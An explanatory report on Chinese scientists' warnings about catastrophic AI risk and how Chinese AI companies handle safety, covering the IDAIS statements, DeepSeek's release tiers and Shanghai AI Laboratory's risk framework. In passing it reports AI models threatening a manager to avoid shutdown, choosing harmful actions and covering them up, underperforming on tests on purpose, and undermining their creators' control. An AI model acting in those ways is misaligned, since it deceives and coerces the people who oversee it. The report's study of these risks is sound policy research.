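# Chinese scientists' warnings about catastrophic AI risk and the safety practice of Chinese AI companies

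## The scientists, the companies and what would count as acting on concern

Several of China's most senior artificial intelligence (AI) scientists, and some of the advisers closest to its government, have publicly warned that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The companies that build China's leading models published very little about that danger until autumn 2026. In May 2023 Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu who had moved to Tsinghua University, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Between 2021 and mid-September 2026, nine leading Chinese developers, including Baidu, released 857 models. The research firm SemiAnalysis found a published safety-test result for 31 of these, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*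 (2026).

The people who gave the warnings are mostly different from those who release the models, and the two groups answer to different institutions.

### The scientific elite

The scientific elite here means senior scientists, heads of state-backed laboratories and policy advisers. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, traces the concern to a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. Many of the best-known people who voice it now work at Tsinghua. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist there, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar of public policy, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, adds diplomatic standing to the same circle. A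 Tsinghua post carries political weight because Chinese academics often advise high-level leaders and bring them policy ideas.

The group also includes the heads of two state-backed laboratories, Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* places both men and the scientist Zhang Bo among the most vocal in China on AI safety, though Western media have covered them less than some others.

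These people can advise, publish, run experiments and speak for China abroad, but they cannot stop a company from releasing a model. In February 2025 several of their institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they presented as China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. Four months later, Singer and his co-authors saw few signs that it would take on domestic work such as testing companies' models.

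### The commercial developers

A commercial developer is a company that trains large AI models and sells products or services built on them. The nine companies in the SemiAnalysis count cover most of the field.

| Company | Ownership and background | Main models |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Listed e-commerce and cloud-computing group | Qwen |
| Tencent | Listed group, owner of the WeChat messaging service | Hunyuan (latest version Hy4) |
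| Baidu | Listed search company | Ernie |
| ByteDance | Grew up in private hands; developer of TikTok | Doubao |
| DeepSeek | Start-up in Hangzhou under the control of its founder, Liang Wenfeng | DeepSeek R1, V4 Pro |
| Zhipu (also Z.ai) | Founded by Tsinghua scientists; listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 | GLM |
| Moonshot | Start-up with venture-capital backing | Kimi |
| MiniMax | Start-up; listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 | MiniMax |
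| StepFun | Start-up with venture-capital backing | Step |

The large groups fund their models from older businesses, while the start-ups depend much more on investors. Lynskey's *LLM History Series* also separates the incumbents from the independent start-ups. When two of the start-ups went public in January 2026, officials from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu were warning that the Chinese sector was stretched too thin and lacked the resources to rival the American giants, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026). DeepSeek raised outside money that autumn. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) put the round at $12 billion or more and listed Tencent among the backers, so one company in the table now has a financial stake in another.

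The companies sell fairly similar products. They run chatbots and assistants for the public and charge other businesses for online access to their models. Most also release some models for free. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes developers around the world building on Alibaba's Qwen. In January 2025, another free model, DeepSeek's R1, caused the chipmaker Nvidia to lose more market value in one day than any American company had before.

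### Catastrophic risk and the vocabulary of company safety

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or worse. It can come from misuse, such as someone using a model to design a pathogen or attack a power grid, or from loss of control, when people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Specialists expect these dangers to come first from the most capable models, which they call "frontier" models, so they call the dangers "frontier risks" and the work meant to prevent them "frontier safety".

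Companies document frontier safety in two main forms, safety frameworks and system cards. In a safety framework, a company publishes the dangerous abilities it tests for and commits in advance to what it will do if it finds them, so far as a company can bind itself. In a system card, which comes with a particular model, the company reports how it tested that model and what risks it found, giving outsiders something to check afterwards.

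Open weights complicate both, because a developer that publishes a model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, lets anyone download, run and alter the model, and cannot take the weights back. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can filter requests and cut off abusive customers. Those protections don't cover downloaded copies, as the Yicai reporter 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an account of a policy that DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026. Hall (2026), in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, uses the popularity of Chinese open-weight models as the main example of how little developer-controlled safeguards can do.

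Under its new policy, DeepSeek will approve hosted services and open weights separately, so a model that is fit for its website does not automatically qualify for download, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Before opening a model's weights, the company will also test the model without server-side protections. Release is the last point at which a company that publishes weights can act effectively on concern about a model, and much of the evidence about Chinese developers is about what they do just before it.

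### One Chinese word for safety and security

English separates safety, which usually concerns accidents and unintended harm, from security, which concerns attackers and threats to the state. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both, so translators have to choose, and they sometimes choose differently within one title. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a Chinese national standard as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The translation's full title begins with "Cybersecurity Technology" and later uses "Basic Safety Requirements", while the Chinese title has *anquan* in both places.

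In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed commitments on AI *anquan*. Among other things, they promised to "red-team" their models, which means probing them with difficult requests to see whether the responses are safe. A company can then say publicly that it red-teams its models for *anquan*. Depending on how they understand *anquan*, readers could take this to mean either that testers try to get the model to help with a biological weapon or check whether it resists being switched off, or that they ask about Taiwan and make sure the answer is politically acceptable.

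Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment took the pledge as evidence of a surprising consensus between leading Chinese and American developers on safeguards against catastrophic risk. China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and political language, thinks this reading is much too generous. It points to standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued a few months after the pledge. These require a developer to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. They list 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" first. A body involved in drafting the standards helped write one set of sample questions, which checks whether a model can identify advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power. A developer could use the whole bank and truthfully report that it had red-teamed its model without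 asking the model any questions about pathogens.

Ten of the seventeen signatories contributed to those standards, so they probably had the political meaning in mind when they signed. They may also have intended the other meaning, and the companies issued the pledge in English as well as Chinese. The wording alone is not enough to determine what they meant.

The political and legal side of *anquan* is more clearly called content security, which means keeping a model's output within Chinese law and political limits. Every developer that offers a public AI service in China has to do this work, because the service must pass a regulatory review, known as filing, before launch. The word "safety" is also applied to problems that are neither political nor catastrophic. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led "safety" benchmark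 whose stated concerns include data leaks and hallucinations (confident false answers), which are real product defects but not catastrophic risks. A company's use of the word "safety" is therefore weak evidence of concern about catastrophe unless the company also names the danger it means.

### Four tests of whether concern has become practice

A company that took catastrophic risk seriously would leave traces of several kinds, and the same four can be looked for at each developer:

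1. staff with a stated remit for catastrophic risk;
2. a written rule that ties test results to decisions;
3. published tests of dangerous abilities;
4. a release or training decision that the company changed as a result.

The criteria are close to those that foreign assessors already use. The *AI Safety Index* (December 2025), a comparison of leading developers by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, found major gaps at Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba in risk assessment disclosure, the completeness of their safety frameworks and governance. It put two American companies, Meta and xAI, in the same tier, so poor results on these measures are not unique to China.

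The first test is staffing, because making people responsible for catastrophic risk costs money and gives them a reason to object. A team that screens a chatbot's political answers doesn't count, however large it is. DeepSeek's ethics committee is a harder case. It has at least seven members and oversees the company's new policy, which covers loss of control among other subjects. But the members come from the management, legal, product and other teams, and presumably keep their existing jobs. The committee makes someone answerable for the risk, but this is much less than having a group of researchers work on it full time.

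For the written rule, a promise to "strengthen" safety is too vague. The rule has to say what the company measures, what result changes the decision, and who decides. DeepSeek's policy has this form. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and for each of them, as Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) sets out, the company sorts its unreleased models into three tiers:

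- L1 models are less capable in that area than the strongest open-weight model already available. DeepSeek may release their weights once they have passed the applicable safety assessment.
- L2 models match or exceed the strongest open-weight model but fall short of the frontier models that other companies offer only through controlled channels. They need further risk analysis, protective measures and the committee's approval.
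- L3 models match or exceed that frontier. DeepSeek may open them only if an assessment shows a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and its red lines, and if it keeps a written record; the committee must approve these too.

DeepSeek will not release a model if it judges the risk unacceptable. But the tiers are relative, so the boundary between L1 and L2 moves up whenever a rival publishes a stronger open model. A model that would have needed the committee's approval one month may not need it the next, even with the same abilities.

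Published tests count as acting on concern only if they address a named danger and a named model. Tencent's 81-page system card for its Hy4 model, which includes outside evaluations of frontier risks, would count. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, calls Tencent the first major Chinese AI company to include such evaluations. Much of the work of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, would not count. In July 2025 it released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu and rated nine of them as medium risk, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that most of the institute's reported results are anonymous, so readers can learn little from them about a particular model. Tests by outsiders provide information about a model, but they are evidence of its maker's safety practice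 only if the company commissioned them or acted on the findings.

Changing a decision is the hardest test to pass, since it usually means giving up time, performance or revenue. 刘 reports two American examples from November 2026: OpenAI said that it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Among the Chinese companies, Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. Other cases are harder to interpret. Alibaba has kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship closed, which limits misuse but also lets the company charge for the model in a way that it could not if anyone could download it. When a decision serves both safety and profit, judging which one motivated the company also requires a stated reason or a clear sign that it gave something up.

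All four tests measure visible practice, because outsiders cannot count what a company does not publish. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the 857 releases, but the companies may have tested some of those models in private. There are hints of such work. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* reports that a researcher who trains AI agents said their team took some of its cues on safety from METR, an American organisation that evaluates models for dangerous abilities. A staff register or published framework would not show that. The tests can also overstate a company's safety practice, since it may publish a rule and then ignore it. DeepSeek's policy was two days old on 5 December 2026, and 刘 doubts whether companies will follow their own rules once safety conflicts with commercial interest.

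## What Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan said, and what they asked of companies

Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan began to warn about catastrophic risk in 2023, three years before DeepSeek published its policy. They also asked companies to address it, and specified what share of their budgets to spend on it. Most of these requests appear in joint statements with foreign colleagues. Individually, Yao mostly describes how people could lose control of AI, Zhang talks about funding research, and Xue talks about how poorly states work together.

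### Andrew Yao on deception and control

Yao won the Turing Award in 2000 for his work on the theory of computation. Theorists can often prove in advance what a conventional algorithm will do, but nobody can yet do this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. In a July 2025 interview in Shanghai with the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Yao gave this as a reason to take safety more seriously (Jin, 2025, *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). He said AGI was arriving faster than people had anticipated, and that several experts thought humans would find it hard to control once it became smarter than them. He was otherwise fairly optimistic, expecting people everywhere to live better as long as safety governance worked, and he recommended Shanghai as a place to develop such governance.

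He had been blunter a month earlier, in June 2025. "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people," he said, and he asked for attention to "existential risks", meaning risks to the survival of humanity. He gave the example of a model that read a manager's internal emails and then threatened the manager to avoid being shut down. The quotations appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. The memo gathers evidence that China wants to cooperate on AI risk, so MIRI naturally chose strong quotations.

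Yao had some grounds for this warning, because researchers at his own institutes had been measuring the behaviour. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, describes an experiment from March 2025. Researchers, some from Yao's institutes at Tsinghua and in Shanghai, put 12 leading language models through 14,400 simulated decisions in settings such as war and pandemics. Many of the models chose harmful actions without being instructed to and then tried to cover them up. The models that reasoned better often carried more risk.

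Yao has also signed warnings about misuse. He and Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, which deals with AI and the life sciences. In April 2026 Yao signed a joint declaration in London on AI-enabled attacks, according to *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, a notice from his own institute, Tsinghua IIIS.

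### Zhang Ya-Qin on uranium and money

In 2023 Zhang compared AI with nuclear technology, saying that if humankind had a choice, it might be best not to discover dangerous materials such as uranium and radium. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) includes the remark in a collection of Chinese and American statements about extreme risk. Zhang said that every technology is like nuclear technology, so his point was less specific to AI than the remark suggests on its own. He also put it as a conditional, which is different from wishing that AI had never been developed. People can't choose what there is to discover, so they are left with managing it.

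Zhang has been more direct than Yao or Xue in asking companies to spend money on AI safety. In October 2023 he called on governments and AI corporations to "invest heavily in frontier AI safety research and engineering", and a month later he named a percentage.

### Xue Lan on agreements between states

Xue studies public policy, and he talks about institutional failure. On 29 April 2026 he joined US senator Bernie Sanders on an online panel about the existential threat of AI. Xue said that the many regional and bilateral agreements on AI were fragmented and less effective than they should be. In February 2025 he had introduced CnAISDA in Paris as a channel for international dialogue on AI safety, a practical response to the same concern.

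Xue described how AI might cause mass death only in the joint texts he signed, and his own remarks contain little addressed to companies. In 2021, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism*, he complained that universities were trying to train engineers but could not get collaboration with enterprises to work. He was talking about training, not safety, but a proposal from Tsinghua about how companies should spend their research money would have to overcome the same weak link between universities and companies.

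### The joint texts

The most important of these texts come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, or IDAIS, a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists agree on a statement and publish it. Yao and Zhang founded the series in 2023 with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Yao and Zhang both signed the first three statements. Xue signed the second, third and fourth.

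Yao, Zhang and Xue also co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which warns of large-scale social harm, malicious use and loss of control over autonomous systems. *Science* published the final version, with 25 authors, in May 2024.

| Text | Asked of governments | Asked of companies |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Oxford, October 2023 | Register models above a capability threshold, including open-source copies; require independent audits; set red lines and be able to shut down any system that crosses them; fund academic and nonprofit safety research | Spend at least a third of AI research and development (R&D) money on safety; show regulators, during training and before release, that a model will not cross the red lines |
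| IDAIS, Beijing, March 2024 | Register models and training runs above a threshold; make access to markets depend on global standards; spend at least a third of AI R&D money on safety | Prove that models will not cross five named red lines; spend at least a third of AI R&D money on safety |
| *Science* paper, May 2024 | Govern ahead of the technology; as funders, put at least a third of budgets into assessing and reducing risk | Put at least a third of budgets into the same work |
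| IDAIS, Venice, September 2024 | Set up an international body for emergency preparedness; mandate regular tests and outside audits | Submit a reasoned case that a system is safe; help to pay for independent research funds |
| IDAIS, Shanghai, July 2025 | Agree on red lines that others can verify | Test models thoroughly and monitor them before and after release |
| IDAIS, London, April 2026 | Protect critical infrastructure; build the capacity to test models for dangerous abilities; require checks on orders for synthetic DNA | Delay risky releases; check the identity of users of the strongest hacking models; research ways to keep dangerous biology out of training data |

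A company could not have carried out most of the Oxford requests by itself. The full text, in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a release from CHAI, Russell's centre at Berkeley, would have developers demonstrate safety to a regulator, send risk assessments to the authorities and give auditors access. All of these measures require a government to act first. But the statement also calls directly on leading developers to commit a third of their AI R&D spending to safety, which any of them could have done immediately.

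The Beijing statement gave developers something definite to test for. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should do:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, which includes building new systems as able as itself;
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
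- carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other lines.

The burden of proof lies with the developer, who can meet it with rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. In 2024 nobody could supply a mathematical proof for a large language model, so in practice developers had to rely on tests.

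Some of the people who could order those tests were present. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, both signed the Beijing statement. The next day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Lee Kai-Fu, the founder of the start-up 01.AI. The organisers' release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), reports that the officials were enthusiastic but does not include the executives' reactions. Several of the companies were slow to act even though they had heard the request from the scientists in person.

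The request for money became weaker at Venice. Under the recommendations, which Gardels reprints in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, states, philanthropists, corporations and experts should support independent research funds that "eventually" grow to a third of AI research and development. The fraction was unchanged, but there was no deadline and no company had to contribute a set share. The demands for proof of safety became stricter. Developers whose models cross an early-warning threshold would have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument of the kind engineers make in other dangerous industries, and explain how their staff incentives favour safety. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, signed the recommendations.

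In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists wrote about present AI systems as well as future ones. They warned that some systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. Yao, Xue, the former vice minister Fu Ying and StepFun co-founder Zhu Yibo signed the statement, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that summer's World AI Conference. The participants again met executives of Chinese technology companies afterwards.

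The London statement is the most concrete, and it most affects companies that release open weights. Its signatories expected that groups with very few resources would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds that trigger tests and delays, and to write these into "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". Delay matters especially for open-weight models. For these, the statement also recommends filtering the most dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data, one of the few protections that might still work after someone downloads the model. The statement sets no spending target. Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Zhang founded, published the text in both languages on its website in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

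Yao, Zhang and Xue were still active in such projects that summer. All three served in a personal capacity on the steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), alongside Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory.

### A tenth of capital or a fifth of researchers

In late November 2023 Zhang proposed that 10% of capital should go to AI safety. Lee Kai-Fu, a former head of Google China who had launched his start-up that July, proposed that at least one-fifth of researchers should work on it. Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) treats Lee's proposal as a sign that industry was starting to take the subject seriously, since he had previously talked about more immediate problems such as deepfakes and bias.

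The two figures measure different things. If capital means the money a company raises, it includes money the company will later spend on chips and data centres, so a tenth is a very large sum. A tenth of the round that DeepSeek raised this autumn would be at least $1.2 billion. Lee's share is easier to check from outside, but it depends on who counts as a safety researcher. A company could get much closer to a fifth by counting its content-security staff as safety researchers. It could also hire safety researchers but give them hardly any computing power.

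Zhang had signed the one-third request only weeks before he suggested a tenth. The two fractions are of different totals, so this was not necessarily a retreat, and he may have wanted a number that investors would take seriously. Sixth Tone also reports that Yao and Xue signed a global call for a third of AI research and development funding that November. This was probably an early version of the *Science* paper, since Xue is not among the Oxford signatories.

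No Chinese developer has announced that it adopted either figure, including Lee's 01.AI and the companies whose leaders signed the Beijing statement. Lee had at least one obvious chance to do so, when 01.AI signed the December 2024 commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance of China. The commitments also promised resources for dedicated safety teams but set no minimum, so a team of two would satisfy them.

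Fu Jie, a visiting scholar at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology who worked on making the inner workings of models understandable, told Sixth Tone that he spent less than 30% of his time on safety because he could not find enough funding for more, especially from industry. According to Concordia AI's figures at the time, the Chinese state had made no major investment in safety research either. If even one large developer had put a tenth of its capital into safety research, it would have changed the field.

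### Do they say it only to foreigners?

Nearly all the joint texts have Western co-signers, and the scientists finished three of the five IDAIS statements in Europe. This gives reason to suspect that the three men say what foreign colleagues want to hear.

Sceptics who know China well make a broader case, which was strongest in the spring of 2023. They argue that Chinese scientists who publish abroad have learned which phrases get a paper accepted, so a sentence about extinction may reflect politeness more than belief. Official statements about safe AI resemble those a government issues after any international event. Chinese rules on training data are real, but they come from worry about social stability, and a state can regulate its nuclear power stations without any interest in nuclear disarmament. China wants to win in AI. A scientist who told a friend in the Politburo, the Communist Party's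 top leadership body, that some Americans favoured limits would have had little chance of persuading them while Washington was cutting off China's access to chips. Finally, people in China take a field seriously when it provides paid jobs, and there were almost none in AI safety.

One reply is that this is an impression of a very large country, based on little evidence, and that many educated Chinese people are receptive to the subject when someone explains it. Another is that the cynicism is mostly justified but does not matter, because Beijing could accept limits without caring about extinction if it fears that powerful AI would threaten stability. That is a fair point about the government, but it does not show whether Yao means what he says.

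The prediction about the Politburo has held up worst. In April 2025 the computer scientist Zheng Nanning briefed its members on AI. Three months later, Concordia AI reports, he warned publicly that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Yao and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton met the Shanghai party secretary, who sits on the Politburo, and safety was on the agenda. By July 2026 Xi Jinping was calling for better measures to prevent loss of control. These events show that a Chinese scientist could raise the subject near the top of the party without obvious harm to his standing, though they don't show what Zheng told the leaders in April or who persuaded whom.

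Comparing the English and Chinese texts is a more direct test, because anyone who wanted to impress foreigners and reassure people at home would soften the Chinese version. The Oxford statement is stronger in Chinese. In the English text, AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", while in the Chinese it *will* (将) pose one. In the English text, developers would demonstrate to regulators' "satisfaction" that their systems will not cross the red lines, while in the Chinese they would prove it to obtain the regulators' approval, which sounds more like a licence. The request for a third of research spending is the same in both.

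The English and Chinese versions of the London statement also match closely, except for two figures near the end. In the English version, trillions of dollars and millions of lives are at stake, while the Chinese version has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. This looks like a translator's mistake with large numbers. It is hard to see a political purpose in it, since it lowers the financial figure but raises the number of deaths.

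Berkeley hosted the Chinese text of the Oxford statement, so it may have had few readers in China. The later documents are better evidence that the three men were willing to give these warnings at home, because Zhang's and Xue's own institutions publicised them where colleagues and students would see them. Zhang's institute put the whole London statement on its news page under a Chinese headline that named him and Yao. A week after the *Science* paper came out, Xue's school, Tsinghua SPPM, published a full translation, *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024), and presented his part in the paper as an honour for the school.

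Logogram makes a similar argument about the scientists Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo: most of their remarks come from Chinese platforms, many from speeches to entirely Chinese audiences, with no promotion in English. Logogram still thinks it plausible that some experts speak about AI safety partly to join a global class of farsighted thinkers, and considers this more likely the more recent and limited their engagement is. Such vanity could motivate remarks in Chinese as well as in English. But it explains Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin less well than it would a newcomer, because they have organised meetings on AI safety since 2023 and Yao's institutes also do experiments.

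The objection about foreign audiences therefore looks weak for Yao, Zhang and Xue. The sceptics' remark about salaries is much harder to answer, but it counts more against the companies and funders who did not pay than against the scientists who asked them to.

### How many senior scientists agree

Wasil and Durgin call the Chinese scholars who worry about existential risk an "influential minority". They searched for Chinese terms such as "existential risk" and looked for statements that acknowledge extreme dangers, so their collection can show that some senior people hold such views but not how common the views are. The collection also includes people who are cited less often, such as the network-security specialist Fang Binxing. He wrote in 2020, before ChatGPT, that AI systems that evolved to defend their own "right to survive" could fight humans and bring disaster.

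Zeng Yi goes further than Yao, Zhang or Xue. He signed the March 2023 open letter that asked for a pause in giant AI experiments, and that July he told the United Nations Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. He added that people had not yet given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them. In April 2026, on the panel with Xue and Sanders, he said there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk. He also supports the international AI Red Lines campaign.

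Huang Tiejun, of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also signed the pause letter and the Beijing red lines. He wrote about machines overtaking the human brain as early as 2015, then with more hope than fear. He has said that investment in dealing with AI's risks should match the passion for developing it, but in the same remark he doubted that this would happen. The gap between warning and practice also exists outside companies. Huang's own academy co-hosted the Beijing dialogue but has not produced much safety research.

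Zhang Bo, a founder of the AI field in China, told an audience at Wuzhen in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of machines only when the machines approached human intelligence, but had already lost it while they were still rudimentary. Unlike the others, he has a commercial stake, as chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products. More recently, the concern has spread to people in official posts. At the safety session of the 2025 World AI Conference, Yu Xiaohui, who heads the state institute CAICT, warned that advanced AI could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

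Even within this group, people disagree about what to fear and what to do. Around the time he warned about control, Zhang Bo dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to make weapons, which the Beijing and London statements treat as a central danger. Huang signed the pause letter but later argued against slowing AI down. He said that one should not blunt a spear because it is too sharp, but build a stronger shield. A company could agree with him and keep its release schedule, as long as it also paid for stronger safeguards.

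Others reject how the discussion is framed. In September 2025 Dong Ting, writing for Tsinghua University's centre for international security (CISS), argued that warnings about AI fail to produce cooperation because countries now compete to define the risk. The blast and fallout of a nuclear weapon can be measured, but no one can prove to everybody whether the greatest danger from AI is unemployment, discrimination or a takeover by superintelligence. She sees American talk of existential risk from frontier models as part of that contest.

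Other experts thought little of large language models. The Jamestown Foundation describes scepticism as the prevailing view among China's elites. It cites a March 2023 survey, compiled by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, in which most experts had a negative attitude to developing such models. That attitude could reflect either fear of the models or doubt that they are worth the money, and the survey predates nearly every model that Chinese companies now sell.

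## Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China AI Safety and Development Association

Zhou Bowen runs Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has its own researchers, computers and models, so he could act on his concern without first persuading a company. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the laboratory tested 18 well-known models against it. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments, an international pledge to produce such frameworks, had fulfilled them by then. CnAISDA, which Yao, Xue and their allies launched in February 2025, has no laboratory and mainly represents China abroad.

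### A state laboratory that also trains models

The laboratory depends on government backing. Elmgren and Guest (2024), in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, looked for Chinese counterparts to the British and American AI safety institutes and listed the laboratory under technical research, evaluations and international cooperation. Fan and Jiang (2026), in *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文：中国在全球AI治理中展现大国担当*, an interview with Zhou, call the laboratory a "national strategic scientific strength", the official label for institutions that carry out the state's research priorities.

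Shanghai AI Laboratory both develops and tests AI models. Its own models are called Shusheng (书生, "scholar"), or Intern in English. In July 2026 it launched Shusheng Duanyan (named after a prized type of inkstone), a platform meant to take scientists from a hypothesis to a physical experiment. That ability is useful for science, but people who worry about AI and biological weapons would want it tested.

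### The 45-degree principle

Zhou wants capability and safety to rise together. He and his colleagues call this the AI-45° Law, which the laboratory's researchers credit to a 2024 paper by Yang and colleagues. On a graph with capability along the bottom and safety up the side, a 45-degree line represents equal gains in both. A developer whose models become capable faster than they become safe falls below the line.

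Zhou explained this more plainly to Fan and Jiang in July 2026. He said he prefers to think of development and safety as climbing a mountain, where each step up needs a secure foothold, rather than as the tug-of-war people used to see. In his view, a climber should neither ignore danger to reach the top nor stand still to stay safe. He separated the risks of AI as a tool, such as cyberattacks, from the risks of AI as something that thinks for itself. He compared the second kind to a tiger cub that looks sweet when small but may turn on people once it has grown.

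The principle fits easily with official policy. Zhou praised China's leaders for sticking to their formula of coordinating development and security while American parties swung back and forth. Zeng Yi, who signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, asks developers to do more than the principle requires.

As a rule for a company, though, the angle means little without agreed units. A developer can measure capability with dozens of standard tests, but no agreed scale equates one point of safety with one point of coding skill, so almost any company could claim to be on the line. The principle also sets no point at which a developer must stop. The laboratory's framework is more useful here because it has thresholds.

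### How the framework works

The first version appeared in July 2025 and the second in July 2026, both written with Concordia AI. A developer who follows the framework goes through six stages:

1. Identify the risks, which fall into four groups: misuse, accidents, loss of control and systemic risks, which arise across society or from many AI systems interacting.
2. Set thresholds. A red line is an outcome that nobody should accept. A yellow line is an early warning that a model could contribute to one.
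3. Analyse the model before development, before deployment and after it.
4. Place the model in a green, yellow or red zone.
5. Reduce the risk, and repeat the assessment until what remains is acceptable.
6. Assign responsibility inside the organisation, through risk committees, review boards and clear lines of accountability.

Version 2.0 has specific red lines for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

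The framework sets the second stage's red and yellow lines through E-T-C analysis, which considers the deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability. For example, the enabling capability might be a model's ability to find the mistake in a failed virology experiment. The threat source might be someone with bad intentions and little laboratory training. The deployment environment is whatever stands between that person and the capability, perhaps a monitored website or nothing. The same model can therefore be tolerable in one setting and dangerous in another, a difference that a test score alone would not show.

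A green-zone model can go into routine use with continued monitoring. A yellow-zone model needs stronger protections and controlled deployment, in which the developer checks who the users are, filters the model's inputs and outputs, and monitors where customers use it. If a model reaches the red zone, the developer has to suspend "development and/or deployment" until it has reduced the risk enough.

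This rule ties results to decisions, and most Chinese companies had no such rule in 2025. But the wording for the red zone is loose enough that a developer could hold back a release, keep training the same model and still comply. That would be a reasonable response to a model that helps strangers make weapons, but a poor one if the developer's own staff are losing control of the model. The developer also decides whether a model is yellow or red, and no outside body has to agree.

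### What the laboratory found in 18 models

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory's report on its first evaluation, covers 18 models available by 10 July 2025. Six came from Alibaba, two from DeepSeek, and the other ten from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Thirteen had open weights, and the sizes ranged from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters.

The researchers first measured general ability with 12 standard benchmarks, in areas such as coding, mathematics and carrying out tasks with software tools, and then ran tests in seven risk areas. They wanted to see whether larger models, or models that reason step by step before answering, carried more risk.

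| Risk area | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Breaking into a server to find a hidden piece of text; turning a software flaw into a working attack unaided | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biology and chemistry | Finding errors in laboratory procedures; answering or refusing questions about hazardous substances | The researchers could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone |
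| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people and of other models through dialogue | Most models in the yellow zone |
| Deception and scheming | Making false statements under pressure; doing badly in a test on purpose | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
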